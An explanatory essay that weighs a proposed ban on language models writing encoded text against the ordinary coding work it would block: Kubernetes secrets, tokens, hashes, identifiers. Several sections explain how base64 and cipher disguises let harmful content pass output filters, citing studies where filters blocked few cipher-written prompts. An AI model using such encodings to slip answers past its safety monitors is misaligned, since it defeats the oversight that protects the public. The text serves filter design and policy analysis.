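# Legitimate uses lost if language models refuse to write encoded text

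## What is encoded text, and why might a model be told not to write it?

Encoded text is text or other data that a program has rewritten in a different set of characters, usually so that it can pass through systems built for plain letters and digits. Pictures in web pages and email attachments often take this form. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also write encoded text, for instance when someone asks for help with software.

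Companies that run language models often place a filter, a second program, between the model and the user to stop answers that could help someone do serious harm. A filter can only screen text it can interpret, and a string such as aGVsbG8= is hard for it to interpret. One proposed remedy is to ban the model from writing text that looks encoded, for any purpose. This would address a real weakness, but it would also stop some ordinary work. How much it would stop depends first on what counts as "encoded", because people use the word for several different things.

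### Encodings, ciphers and hashes

Here is the word "hello" in four unreadable forms, all of them harmless.

| Method | "hello" becomes | Kind | Who can recover the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | aGVsbG8= | encoding | anyone |
| Hexadecimal | 68656c6c6f | encoding | anyone |
| ROT13 | uryyb | cipher | anyone who knows the method |
| SHA-256 | 2cf24dba… (64 characters in all) | hash | nobody, except by guessing |

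An encoding rewrites data in another alphabet by a public rule that anyone can reverse. GNU's *basenc*, a free command-line tool, converts data into base64, hexadecimal and several other encodings, and its "decode" option converts the data back without a password. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the internet standard for these formats, warns that they hide a password from the eye but give it no real protection. People have revealed their passwords by pasting a record of a network exchange into a problem report, not realizing that the encoded password could be decoded.

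A cipher also rewrites text by a rule, but the result is meant only for people who have a key or know the method. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so h becomes u and e becomes r. The alphabet has 26 letters, so a second pass restores the original. ROT13 is about as weak as a cipher can be, and its method is so well known that it is almost an ordinary encoding. People usually use it to hide a punchline or the answer to a puzzle. Modern ciphers depend on a secret key, and neither a person nor a filter can read the text without it.

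A hash is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from data. SHA-256 turns any input, whether a word or a whole film, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. No known method computes the input from the hash. A person can only hash guesses and compare the results, which works for a common word like "hello" but not for a long random key. Programmers use hashes for tasks such as checking that a file has arrived intact.

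The hash in the table uses the same 16 characters as the hexadecimal string above it, and nobody could tell by eye which of them contains a word. Decoding shows the difference here, since 68656c6c6f yields five letters, while 2cf24dba yields a comma, a capital M and two bytes outside the basic English character set. But decoding does not always settle the question, because an encrypted message or a compressed picture also decodes to gibberish. The useful category for judging a ban is therefore *encoded-looking text*, all of which the blanket ban covers. The term means any string that a reader or filter cannot read as ordinary language, whether or not it hides anything.

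### How base64 works

Computers store data in bytes of 8 bits each. A byte can take 256 values, many of which correspond to no printable character, and some systems accept only plain English characters. Base64 avoids this problem by regrouping the bits in sixes. Six bits have only 2⁶ = 64 possible values, so each value can have its own printable character: A to Z stand for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and the plus sign and slash for 62 and 63.

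Take the word "Man":

1. The letters M, a and n have the byte values 77, 97 and 110. In binary these are 01001101, 01100001 and 01101110.
2. Run together they make 24 bits, which the program cuts into four groups of six: 010011, 010110, 000101, 101110.
3. Those groups have the values 19, 22, 5 and 46.
4. The characters for those values are T, W, F and u.

So "Man" becomes "TWFu", and the data grows by a third because three bytes become four characters. An input of *n* bytes gives 4 × ⌈*n*/3⌉ characters, where the brackets mean rounding up. The word "hello" has five bytes, so two are left after the first group of three. The program adds two zero bits to complete the last group of six and writes an equals sign in place of the fourth character, which is why aGVsbG8= ends with one. Hexadecimal is simpler but bulkier, with two characters for every byte.

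Base64 encodes the same word differently depending on where the word starts in the text, because a group of six bits can span two letters. A computer looking for a forbidden word therefore has to decode the string first, which takes almost no time.

### What an output filter does

An output filter is a separate program or model that checks an answer before or while the user receives it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers retrained a language model to estimate, after every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the full answer is to be harmful, which here meant helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. Microsoft runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through a group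 of classifiers. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an automated check that can delay an answer and may then keep the user from seeing it.

Any such filter produces some false positives, which are harmless answers that the filter blocks or the model refuses. On real traffic, Sharma and colleagues measured a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a false-positive rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, or one in 2,000, for the successor system. Both filters look for a narrow class of weapons content. Their rates can't be used as the error rate of a rule against encoded-looking text, because that rule would act on a different set of answers, a much larger share of them harmless.

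The case for such a rule is that these filters score meaning, and if a filter does not recover the meaning of a string, its score reflects only the surface of the text. A dangerous recipe may then score the same as a holiday photograph. Filter models often let disguised content pass. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, found that two openly available ones blocked at most 2 in 100 harmful prompts written in cipher, though they could not establish whether the filters failed to decode the text or decoded it and let it through anyway. Because users can ask for an answer in a different format, a safeguard that stops working when they do offers little protection against a determined person.

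Network engineers long ago faced a version of this problem when deciding what a firewall should do if it breaks. A contributor to the Cisco Community forum explains that a firewall that fails open lets all traffic through, while one that fails closed blocks everything. A US defence requirement listed by STIG Viewer (2018) is that firewalls fail closed. Uninspected traffic puts the whole network at risk, and an attacker could otherwise break the firewall on purpose to get in. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes failing open. For a language model, failing closed means blocking whatever the filter cannot inspect. The risk of deliberate failure is especially relevant here, because asking a model for a different format is far easier than breaking a firewall.

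The firewall comparison doesn't hold for frequency, because firewalls rarely fail and engineers repair them when they do. Encoded-looking text appears in answers even when everything is working, so every day a fail-closed rule would affect people who had done nothing unusual.

Filters can read some encodings more easily than others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's newer filter, mentions base64 as a disguise that a filter can interpret from the answer alone. The team also built a filter that checks the question and answer together, for answers whose meaning depends on the question. In attacks by recruited testers, serious breaches fell from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, although the lower figure rests on only two breaches and the filter cost about 50% more to run. Developers can evidently close some of the gap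 without banning any format. A filter still can't read encrypted text, though, because context doesn't supply the key.

Disguising an exchange also makes a model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, a set of difficult science questions, it answered 74.2% correctly in plain form, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that disguised the exchange. Lower accuracy makes a hidden answer less useful to an attacker, which reduces the benefit of banning it. However, the wide gap between the two results suggested to the researchers that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

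### Three forms of the ban

"No encoded text" could mean any of three rules, and they catch different things.

The simplest rule bans a list of named formats, such as base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 and Morse code. Everyone can know in advance what it forbids. It would block a small base64 icon that a programmer wants to embed in a web page, a Morse exercise for someone learning amateur radio, and, on a strict reading of "hexadecimal", the web color code #ff6600, a shade of orange. It would also allow any format that nobody thought to list.

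A wider rule forbids anything the filter cannot read. This rule is fail-closed in the full sense and addresses the safety worry most directly, but it would block hashes, encryption keys and compressed files, along with innocent prose in a language or script on which the filter had little training. What it blocks depends as much on the filter as on the text. A filter that decodes base64 would let the programmer's icon through, and one trained on fewer languages would block more letters home. The filter that Sharma and colleagues describe produces a score for harm, and a low score can mean either that the text is harmless or that the filter could not read it. Enforcing the rule would therefore require a separate signal for unreadable text.

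A program can look for encoded text statistically, by comparing a string's letter frequencies and letter sequences with those of ordinary text and blocking whatever is too improbable. This approach has some basis, since Josefsson noted that base encodings leave a characteristic distribution of characters. But text can be improbable without being encoded. A random password, a table of product codes, a protein sequence written in letters and a nonsense word in a children's poem all differ from ordinary prose, and a filter might block every one of them. Any threshold the operator sets will block some harmless text. The filter could also miss short encoded strings such as "uryyb", which is "hello" in ROT13 but could pass for a surname.

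Taken literally, the blanket ban is closest to the rule against anything unreadable. An operator who wanted to enforce it today would probably resort to lists and statistics, and would have to accept the errors they produce.

### Refusing to write and cutting off

An operator can put any of these rules into the model or into the filter, and the choice affects the user's experience. A model trained to follow the rule declines to write the string. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 documentation that developers used to train models either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright, and that it moved to "safe-completions", a training method centred on the safety of the answer. Under a ban, a model trained this way could leave out the encoded string and explain how to produce it with a tool on the user's own computer.

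A filter that stops the stream cannot do this. If the icon is near the top of a long web page, the user gets only the lines before it and loses the rest of the page, including hundreds of lines that contain no encoded text. The advantage for the operator is consistency, because a simple program that looks for a named format applies the same test every time, while a model trained to refuse can sometimes fail to refuse.

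It can be hard for users to tell whether a refusal came from a content filter or from the model. A developer on Microsoft's support forum had switched off the content filters and still received refusals, which Jha (2025), a moderator there, judged had probably come from the model. Anyone counting false positives has to include both kinds of refusal.

### How close providers come to a blanket ban

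The blanket ban is a proposal. The filter documentation from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI does not show any of them applying it in full.

*Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, October 2025) shows customers how to set up optional "zero-tolerance" blocking of encoded content in prompts and answers. The block can cover encodings in general or a single format, such as Morse code. AWS suggests considering it for high-security settings. Its milder measures let encoded prompts through, but check the model's answers and block requests for encoded output. They don't try to decode every prompt, partly because AWS says this could cause false positives on product codes, technical documentation and code examples.

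Microsoft counts asking a model for encoded output as a form of attack in its Prompt Shields, which customers can set to block the attacks it detects or only record them. The same product has an optional setting that converts outside documents into base64, itself a form of encoding, before the model receives them, so that the model gives less weight to any instructions hidden inside.

Anthropic's rule is narrower. Sharma and colleagues trained their input filter to block attempts to set up coded communication, or to disguise an answer so that nobody could understand it without the question. Base64 on its own does not fit that description, though Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns users that encoded strings can set the filters off. OpenAI's page on its extra checks concerns biology and cybersecurity and does not name a forbidden format. This evidence does not cover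 Google, Meta, xAI, or the many businesses that build products on other companies' models. Any of those businesses could turn on a setting like the one AWS describes for all of its users.

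## Which programming tasks need encoded text in the answer?

Programmers using such a product would run into the block during routine work. Some encoding exists for old systems that accept only plain text, but Josefsson notes that new systems can also use it so that people can handle the data in a text editor. The formats are still current enough that Josefsson published a draft replacement for the 2006 standard in October 2025.

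The harm a ban does depends partly on whether the model has to write the encoded string itself. Often it could instead write a command that produces the string on the user's computer, or write plain text if the software accepts it. Whether these alternatives work depends on the format and the task. For example, someone who asks why an existing string doesn't work usually needs an answer that quotes it.

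### Passwords in configuration files and login headers

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, keeps passwords in objects called Secrets. In a configuration file, the username "admin" looks like this:

`username: YWRtaW4=`

The field holds base64 because a Secret can contain any kind of data, including files that are not text. StackState's *How to create and manage secrets in Kubernetes* gives an example in which someone enters plain text there and Kubernetes rejects the file with the message "illegal base64 data at input byte 5". The example password, `super_password`, has an underscore at position 5, counting from zero, and standard base64 does not use underscores.

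Some plain text is also valid base64. The word `password` has eight letters, all in the base64 alphabet, so Kubernetes would accept it and decode it into six meaningless bytes. The user would discover the mistake only when a program failed to log in.

A model seldom has to write these strings itself. Kubernetes' official guide, *Managing Secrets*, describes a second field, `stringData`, that takes plain text, although it works poorly with server-side apply, one method of making updates. The command `kubectl create secret` also takes the plain password and encodes it.

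Troubleshooting is harder if the model can't write the encoded string. The guide tells users to run `echo -n 'admin' | base64`, where `-n` stops `echo` from adding a line break. Without `-n`, the output is `YWRtaW4K` instead of `YWRtaW4=`, and the stored username ends in an invisible line break. A model that could write neither string could still suggest checking for a line break, but it couldn't show the user which character was wrong.

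Many web services use a login method called HTTP Basic authentication, in which the browser or program sends the username and password in a header:

`Authorization: Basic YWRtaW46dGVzdA==`

This is `admin:test` in base64. The encoding lets passwords contain characters that a header could not otherwise carry safely. If the string is missing or wrong, the server refuses the request. Here too, a command can replace the encoded text, since `curl -u admin:test` builds the header and most programming languages have a function for it. But if a tool has a settings box that accepts only the finished header, its user needs the encoded string itself.

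### Login tokens, test data and email

After a login, many websites give the browser a JSON Web Token, a short signed statement of who the user is. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, designed it for places where space is tight, such as headers and web addresses. Their example, with a line break before each period for display, is:

```
eyJ0eXAiOiJKV1QiLA0KICJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiJ9
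.eyJpc3MiOiJqb2UiLA0KICJleHAiOjEzMDA4MTkzODAsDQogImh0dHA6Ly9leGFtcGxlLmNvbS9pc19yb290Ijp0cnVlfQ
.dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
```

The first part of the token gives the signing method. The second gives the issuer, "joe", and an expiry time in March 2011. Both are written in a variant of base64 that uses a hyphen and an underscore in place of the plus sign and slash, which cause trouble in web addresses. The third part is a signature, which a program computes from the other two with a secret key. An application must reject the token if any step of the check fails, so changing one character makes it unusable.

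A model could write the first two parts of a token, but it can't realistically work out the signature without a program. A developer who needs a working token would do better with a few lines of code that call a token library. In documentation, a placeholder such as `YOUR_TOKEN` is enough. But to show a beginner how the text between the periods turns into a name and an expiry date, the model has to print that text.

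Some tests need the literal string. A programmer who writes a new base64 encoder has to compare its output with answers known to be right, and Josefsson's standard supplies a list for this purpose, including:

`BASE64("foobar") = "Zm9vYmFy"`

A command that generates the encoded text is a poor substitute for the text itself when testing a new encoder. If the test ran the new encoder to produce its expected answer, the encoder would pass even if it was wrong. The test could call a second, trusted encoder, but a fixed list of short encoded strings is simpler and doesn't depend on other software that may not exist on the device.

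Email attachments rely on base64 because the mail system grew up around short lines of plain text. Inside a message, an attached file containing the word "Hello" looks like this:

```
Content-Transfer-Encoding: base64

SGVsbG8=
```

MIME, the standard for email attachments, limits each encoded line to 76 characters, and a MIME decoder may skip characters that aren't part of the encoding. Josefsson requires other decoders to reject such characters unless their own specification allows them, so the same damaged string can decode in an email program and fail elsewhere. Programmers whose software sends email rarely see these rules because the mail library encodes the file. A model would need to write the encoded string mainly for someone building or testing software that reads raw messages.

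### Web addresses and character escapes

Web addresses cannot contain spaces, and some other characters have a special role in them. Percent-encoding replaces each problem character with a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, as in this example from Masinter's *The "data" URL scheme* (1998):

`A%20brief%20note`

Leaving out the encoding can cause subtle errors. In a web address ending in `?q=R&D`, the ampersand marks the start of a new field, so the server searches for "R" and ignores the rest. The correct form is `?q=R%26D`.

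A program can encode text for a URL with a function such as JavaScript's `encodeURIComponent`, but when people ask a model for a link, the answer has to contain the complete address. The address of a page about São Paulo may contain `S%C3%A3o_Paulo`, and a page title in Russian or Hindi can become a hundred or more characters with hardly any readable letters. Most browsers also accept the address in its original script, but other software that handles links often doesn't.

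Programming languages have a similar device for single characters. In many of them a programmer can write "café" as:

`"caf\u00e9"`

Writing é as the escape `\u00e9` keeps a file in basic English characters, which protects it from older tools that garble accents. Modern tools handle é directly, so a model could usually just write the letter. Invisible characters are a better reason to keep escapes. A zero-width space takes up no room on the screen, and a programmer who wants to remove it from a customer's text has to specify it in the code. Reviewers can see the character if it is written as `\u200b` but not if it is typed directly, so a ban on escapes would make the program harder to inspect.

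### Bytes for small devices and damaged files

Thermostats, toys and other small devices often have no file storage, so programmers put pictures and fonts into the program as lists of numbers. This is an 8-by-8-pixel smiling face:

`{0x3C, 0x42, 0xA5, 0x81, 0xA5, 0x99, 0x42, 0x3C}`

A small picture can be stored as a list of hexadecimal numbers, one for each row. If the first number is 3C, which is 00111100 in binary, it lights the four pixels in the middle of the top row. A wrong digit would spoil one row. The same kind of list can hold the commands that start up a display, and a wrong digit there may leave the screen blank.

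If the picture already exists as a file, a command such as `xxd -i face.bin` converts it to a list of numbers. If the user has asked the model to draw the face, there is no file to convert, so the model has to write the numbers itself. It could write the rows in binary, which is easier for a person to read, but a filter would probably be just as likely to flag 64 ones and zeros.

Programmers also look at raw bytes when a file won't open. A hex dump, a listing of the file's bytes in hexadecimal, should begin like this for a PNG image:

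`89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A`

The second, third and fourth bytes in a PNG file are the letters PNG. The designers also included the pair 0D 0A, a Windows line break, so that damage would show. If a program mistakes the image for text and converts its line breaks, the 0D disappears. The user can produce a hex dump of the file with a command, but to diagnose the problem the model has to give the correct bytes.

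### Images and scripts inside web pages

A web page normally loads each picture from a separate file. A data URI puts the picture into the page itself, as a string that begins like this:

`<img src="data:image/gif;base64,R0lGODdhMAAw…`

The advantage is that the page still works when someone emails it or opens it offline. Masinter meant the format for small items. His own example, a 48-by-48-pixel picture, takes more than 350 characters, and he thought it was probably near the limit of usefulness. If the string is missing, the browser shows a broken image. Damage in the middle may spoil part or all of the picture.

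Masinter also foresaw the concern behind the ban. He warned that organizations that use firewalls to block certain file types would find it hard to screen for those types inside data URIs. His warning is still fair, because a data URI can contain any type of file and its label may be false.

For an existing photograph or logo, the model can leave a gap in the page and give the user a command that produces the encoded text to fill it. With GNU's encoder, the command is `basenc --base64 --wrap=0 logo.png`, where `--wrap=0` keeps the output on one line. A new drawing doesn't need base64, because it can go into the page as readable text in SVG, a picture format that describes shapes in words and numbers.

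Web developers also shrink their scripts before publishing them, so that pages load faster. The process, called minification, removes spaces and shortens names. A function that began as `function add(first, second) { return first + second; }` may end up as:

`function add(n,r){return n+r}`

The browser runs both the same way, but the first has 54 characters and the second has 29. Larger scripts become long unbroken lines that look like gibberish to most people and could well trigger a statistical filter. A ban on writing them would do developers little harm, because a model can write the readable version and a standard tool can shrink it. The ban would be a nuisance when a user asks what a minified script does, or wants a small change to a script that exists only in minified form.

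To find errors in a minified script, developers use a source map, a file that links each position in the short version to the original line:

`{"version":3,"sources":["app.js"],"names":[],"mappings":"AAAA"}`

The last field packs numbers into base64 characters. Each A is a zero, so this map links the start of the output to the start of the original. Without a source map, the page still runs, but a developer debugging it sees only the compressed script. A wrong map is worse because it points to the wrong line. Minification tools produce these maps automatically, so a model has almost no reason to write one except to explain the format.

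### Are models accurate enough to encode by hand?

Someone who favors the ban could reply that models should not write encoded strings anyway, because nobody should rely on the result. A model that writes base64 directly, without running a program, may get a character wrong, whereas a program will not.

Models learned base64 in training, and Hartmann (2024), in *LLMs Understand Base64*, thinks this is because it is common on web pages and learning the rule is easier than memorizing every example. *Base64Bench*, a test from October 2025, had each model encode and decode 1,700 texts of 34 types, from common words to random keys, for a total of 3,400 tasks. The models had no tools and could reply only with the finished string. GPT-5 ran on its minimal reasoning setting and the others without reasoning, so the scores apply to models that answer at once. A model that worked through the bits step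 by step might do better.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 75.9% of its answers perfect. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 73.7% and GPT-5 65.8%. Most models decoded better than they encoded. Accuracy also depended heavily on length. All but the smallest models were good or perfect at encoding common words, web addresses and error messages. With random strings of about 130 characters, roughly the length of a login token, Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded 42% perfectly and decoded 58%. It perfectly encoded only one string of about 800 characters, and no model perfectly encoded any of the private keys, which have about 1,700 characters.

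A rough calculation shows why length matters so much. Suppose that the model is equally likely to slip at every character. Then a success rate of 42% at 130 characters implies a rate of about

P(*n*) = 0.42^(*n*/130)

for a random string of *n* characters. That is one mistake in about 150 characters. The formula gives 90% for a 16-character password and 0.5% for 800 characters. The benchmark had 50 samples of each type, so one success at 800 characters is 2%, which is in the same region.

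Many of the failed answers were almost correct. *Base64Bench* also measured how similar each answer was to the correct text by counting the single-character changes needed to make them match. Accepting answers that were at least 95% similar raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 75.9% to 91.6%. At that threshold, a 130-character string could pass with six wrong characters. A reader can guess the intended word in a sentence with one wrong letter, but nobody can guess the correct characters in a key or token.

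A small error can also go unnoticed. If the model writes `YWRtaX4=` instead of `YWRtaW4=`, the string is still valid base64, and Kubernetes would store the username `admi~` without reporting an error.

All the models in *Base64Bench* are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are very good at decoding. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models recovered 86 or 87 of 87 messages from base64 and 53 to 55 of 56 from hexadecimal. Encoding is a separate skill, and in the 2025 results models were usually worse at it than at decoding.

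So the objection is right for long strings, and some researchers already work that way. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well models analyze malicious scripts, gives some of its models conversion tools that can decode text and also encode it into base64 and hexadecimal. It tells those models that "guessed decodings are not acceptable".

The objection is much weaker for short strings. Models were already reliable on common words in 2025, and many of the examples above, such as `%20` or `YWRtaW4=`, are at most one word long. People make mistakes with these formats too. Masinter's standard gives `%be%fg%be` as an example of encoded Greek, which is invalid because g is not a hexadecimal digit.

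More importantly, inaccuracy is only a reason to stop a model from computing encoded strings, and the ban also stops it from copying correct ones. An answer may need to include a string that a program encoded, a test value from a published standard, or a string that the user pasted in and wants back with the rest of a corrected file.

In those cases the model only has to copy, and how well it copies depends on the string. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to reproduce strings of lowercase letters, 50 for each length and type. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter. Given 300 identical characters, versions of Qwen3.5 wrote too many, stopped too soon or returned nothing.

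*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tests used strings full of repeated patterns, and lists of 200 to 500 measurements that the model had to reformat for a Python program. Accuracy fell as the input grew longer, often to well below 50%. Wen and colleagues think that models find their place partly by searching the original for the last few characters they wrote. Those characters occur only once in a random string, but a repetitive string contains them in many places, and the model can continue from the wrong one.

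By this reasoning, a model should copy a random key or a signature well, since such strings hardly repeat. It is more likely to make mistakes with a picture that has a large blank area. Three zero bytes become `AAAA` in base64, so the blank part may turn into hundreds of A's in a row, and a byte array for the same picture would have a long run of `0x00`. This weakness may not last, because both teams built small models that track position in a different way and copy repetitive text far more reliably.

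An agent, a model that works by running commands and editing files, can avoid copying by having the program write its output straight into the file. In a chat without tools, the user has to run the command. That is easy for most programmers, but not for someone on a phone or a locked-down school computer.

### A login page in one file

Suppose that a developer asks for a small page that checks whether a company's test login works. It should be a single file, so that a colleague can open it without installing anything, and it should have an orange icon. The model might write this:

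```
1  <!doctype html>
2  <title>Login check</title>
3  <link rel="icon" href="data:image/gif;base64,R0lGODlhAQABAIAAAP9mAAAAACwAAAAAAQABAAACAkQBADs=">
4  <p id="msg">Checking...</p>
5  <script>
6  const $=i=>document.getElementById(i),s=(i,t)=>{$(i).textContent=t};
7  fetch("/login?team=R%26D", {
8    headers: {Authorization: "Basic YWRtaW46dGVzdA=="}
9  }).then(r => s("msg", r.ok ? "Login works" : "Login failed"));
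10 </script>
```

Line 3 contains an entire image, a single orange pixel that the browser stretches to fill the icon. Line 6 is a minified helper that changes the message on the page. Lines 7 and 8 send the test username and password to the server.

A blanket ban would remove lines 3 and 8, which contain base64. It might also remove line 6, depending on how the filter scores compressed code, and line 7, depending on whether the rule counts percent-encoding as encoded text.

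| Line | Removed by a blanket ban? | Effect if only this line is missing | Readable replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | the browser shows its default icon | an SVG drawing of an orange square |
| 6 | possibly | the message stays at "Checking..." | the same helper with spaces and full names |
| 7 | possibly | the script does not run at all | `encodeURIComponent("R&D")` |
| 8 | yes | the page sends no password | `"Basic " + btoa("admin:test")` |

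Losing line 8 causes the most trouble. The rest of the script is still valid, so the page opens normally, sends a request without a password and shows "Login failed". The developer might spend an afternoon looking for a fault in the server, which is working correctly.

A filter that stops the stream, instead of deleting single lines, would leave the developer with only the first two.

A model that followed the ban skillfully could avoid all of this. `btoa` is the browser's built-in base64 function, so the replacement for line 8 sends the same header, and a colleague can see in the code which username and password it uses. With all four replacements, the page works as before and is arguably easier to maintain.

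The icon can be replaced only because it is a plain orange square. If the developer had supplied the company's logo as an image file, the model would have to leave line 3 unfinished and explain how to run the encoder and paste in the result. A developer can do that quickly, but the colleague who wanted a file that just opens would probably need help.

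## Can coding work go on without hashes, keys and long identifiers?

A filter that decodes base64 could pass most of the strings in that login page, because it would find a username, a password and a one-pixel picture inside them. Decoding does not help with a hash. When a programmer installs version 4.17.21 of lodash, a popular JavaScript library, the installer npm records this value:

`sha512-v2kDEe57lecTulaDIuNTPy3Ry4gLGJ6Z1O3vE1krgXZNrsQ+LFTGHVxVjcXPs17LhbZVGedAJv8XZ1tvj5FvSg==`

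The part after the hyphen is valid base64, but it decodes to 64 bytes that mean nothing to a reader. They are a SHA-512 hash of the package. Saltworks' *SHA-256* explains that hashing throws information away, so no decoder can recover the package from the hash.

The operator of a decoding filter must therefore either block all hashes and random identifiers or let encrypted text through with them. Supporters of a ban are right that 64 arbitrary bytes can hold a short encrypted message that nobody could detect by inspecting the string.

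### What these strings do

Git, the program that most software teams use to record changes, names every saved change (a "commit") by its hash. The first commit in Git's own history is:

`e83c5163316f89bfbde7d9ab23ca2e25604af290`

Git computes a commit's hash from the files, the author, the date, the description and the previous commit, so nobody can choose a more readable one. People and agents use the hash to inspect or undo a particular change, and Git accepts just the first few characters if only one commit matches them. A wrong character usually produces an error message, because seven hexadecimal characters allow 268 million combinations and almost all projects have only a tiny fraction of that many commits. Anthropic lists git hashes among the things that can set off its filters.

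The lodash value above comes from a lock file, which lists the exact version of every outside package that a program uses. npm hashes each package it downloads and won't install one whose hash doesn't match the value in the lock file, which protects the user from damaged or altered files. One wrong character in that value makes npm reject a good package. A project with 1,000 packages has about 95,000 characters of these values.

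Browsers do the same check for scripts that a web page loads from another company's server. The feature is called Subresource Integrity, and the page's author switches it on by adding a hash:

`integrity="sha384-oqVuAfXRKap7fdgcCY5uykM6+R9GqQ8K/uxy9rx7HNQlGYl1kPzQho1wx4JwY8wC"`

If one character of the hash in a script's `integrity` attribute is wrong, the browser won't run the script, and the page may appear with buttons that do nothing. If the attribute is missing, the page works normally but has no protection against tampering with the script. A model that obeyed a ban on encoded text by leaving the attribute out would make the page less safe, and the user would probably never notice.

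Software publishers print a checksum, usually a SHA-256 hash, next to a download. The user hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the printed value. A wrong character in the printed value makes a good file look corrupt, so the user may download it again several times or give up.

Other long strings name things or establish who someone is:

| String | Example | What it does | Effect of one wrong character |
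|---|---|---|---|
| UUID | `3f2b8c1e-9d47-4a6b-8e15-7c0d2f9a6b34` | names one record, such as an order | the program finds no such record |
| Cloud resource name | `arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:123456789012:instance/i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890` | names one rented server | the command fails |
| Certificate | `MIID…`, often 1,000 to 2,000 characters | helps a browser confirm that it has reached the right website | the browser or the server rejects it |
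| SSH public key | `ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3NzaC1lZDI1NTE5…` | tells a server whom to let in | the owner can't log in |
| Ethereum address | `0x` and 40 hexadecimal characters | receives payments | the money may be gone for good |

Some of these are partly readable. The cloud name includes the type of server and its region, and a decoded certificate contains the website's name and an expiry date, along with a key and a signature that look random. In an Ethereum address, the pattern of capital and small letters can act as a checksum. Wallet software that checks the pattern catches nearly all typing errors, but an address written entirely in small letters has no checksum.

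None of these strings is secret. A public key exists to be handed out, and a website sends its certificate to every visitor.

### Copying an identifier into the next command

Models usually find these strings in a file or a tool's response and only have to copy them, which agents do constantly. In an example from Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, an agent looks up a user named Jane and needs the ID from the response to send her a message. An agent likewise needs a Slack conversation's identifier to fetch the replies in it. Anthropic shows the same Slack result with identifiers, at 206 tokens, and without them, at 72, but an agent with only the shorter version can't fetch the replies.

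*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) surveys the identifiers that deployed tools show to agents, and finds ticket numbers, message timestamps and several kinds of UUID. Wen and colleagues mention agents that copy settings from a configuration file into a function call. If the filter also checks the commands that a model writes, a ban would stop such agents after they read the file but before they make the call.

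Guo and colleagues found that leading models copied random strings of up to 3,000 characters almost perfectly, so a 95-character integrity value should be easy to copy. But their prompts contained almost nothing except the string, whereas an agent may be in the middle of a long working session full of similar hashes. They tested 50 strings per length, so even a perfect score could not rule out an error rate of up to about 6%, which would matter in a task with many steps.

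Engineers report more trouble in practice. *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors* (Bhayani, 2026) describes models filling in plausible UUIDs that don't exist in the system. Anthropic found that Claude retrieved information more precisely when tools replaced UUIDs with readable names or simple numbers. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, has a separate error category for invented IDs and similar values. Bhayani attributes the errors to models making up identifiers instead of looking them up. If that is the usual mistake, these reports are compatible with the copying tests.

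A developer who controls a tool can reasonably number its records 1, 2, 3, and a supporter of the ban could argue that agents would be better off without long identifiers anyway. But this doesn't help with Git's commits or another company's database. Short numbers also make errors riskier, because an agent that writes 4812 instead of 4821 may close a different customer's ticket, while a UUID with one wrong digit almost certainly matches nothing.

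A ban therefore does the most damage when a model needs to copy a string. The string is correct and harmless, the next step often depends on it, and it may have no readable substitute.

### Computing a hash without a program

A ban on computing hashes by hand would prevent very little legitimate use, because models can rarely do it. A hash has to be exactly right, and changing even one letter of the input produces a value that bears no resemblance to the original. SHA-256 turns "hello" into a value that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3.

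*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes hashing in a benchmark of tasks that may or may not need a tool. The easy questions include the MD5 hash of "hello" because a model may have memorized it. (MD5 is an older and shorter hash than SHA-256.) The hard questions use hash functions that the researchers altered, so no model can have seen the answers. Six models working without tools averaged 69.4% on the easy tasks and 15.5% on the hard ones, though most of these tasks did not involve hashing.

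*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether a model could compute a whole MD5 hash one step at a time. MD5 scrambles four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a tool for each small calculation. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry the four numbers from one call to the next. With the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of those were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, including some that the researchers aborted during development.

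The most common mistake was putting the four numbers back in the wrong order after a round. In other runs the model skipped rounds or stopped early. SHA-256 would be harder, since it has the same number of rounds, 64, but keeps eight numbers instead of four. Stronger models would presumably do better than gpt-oss-120b, but the command `sha256sum file.iso` gives the right answer every time and usually takes seconds or less.

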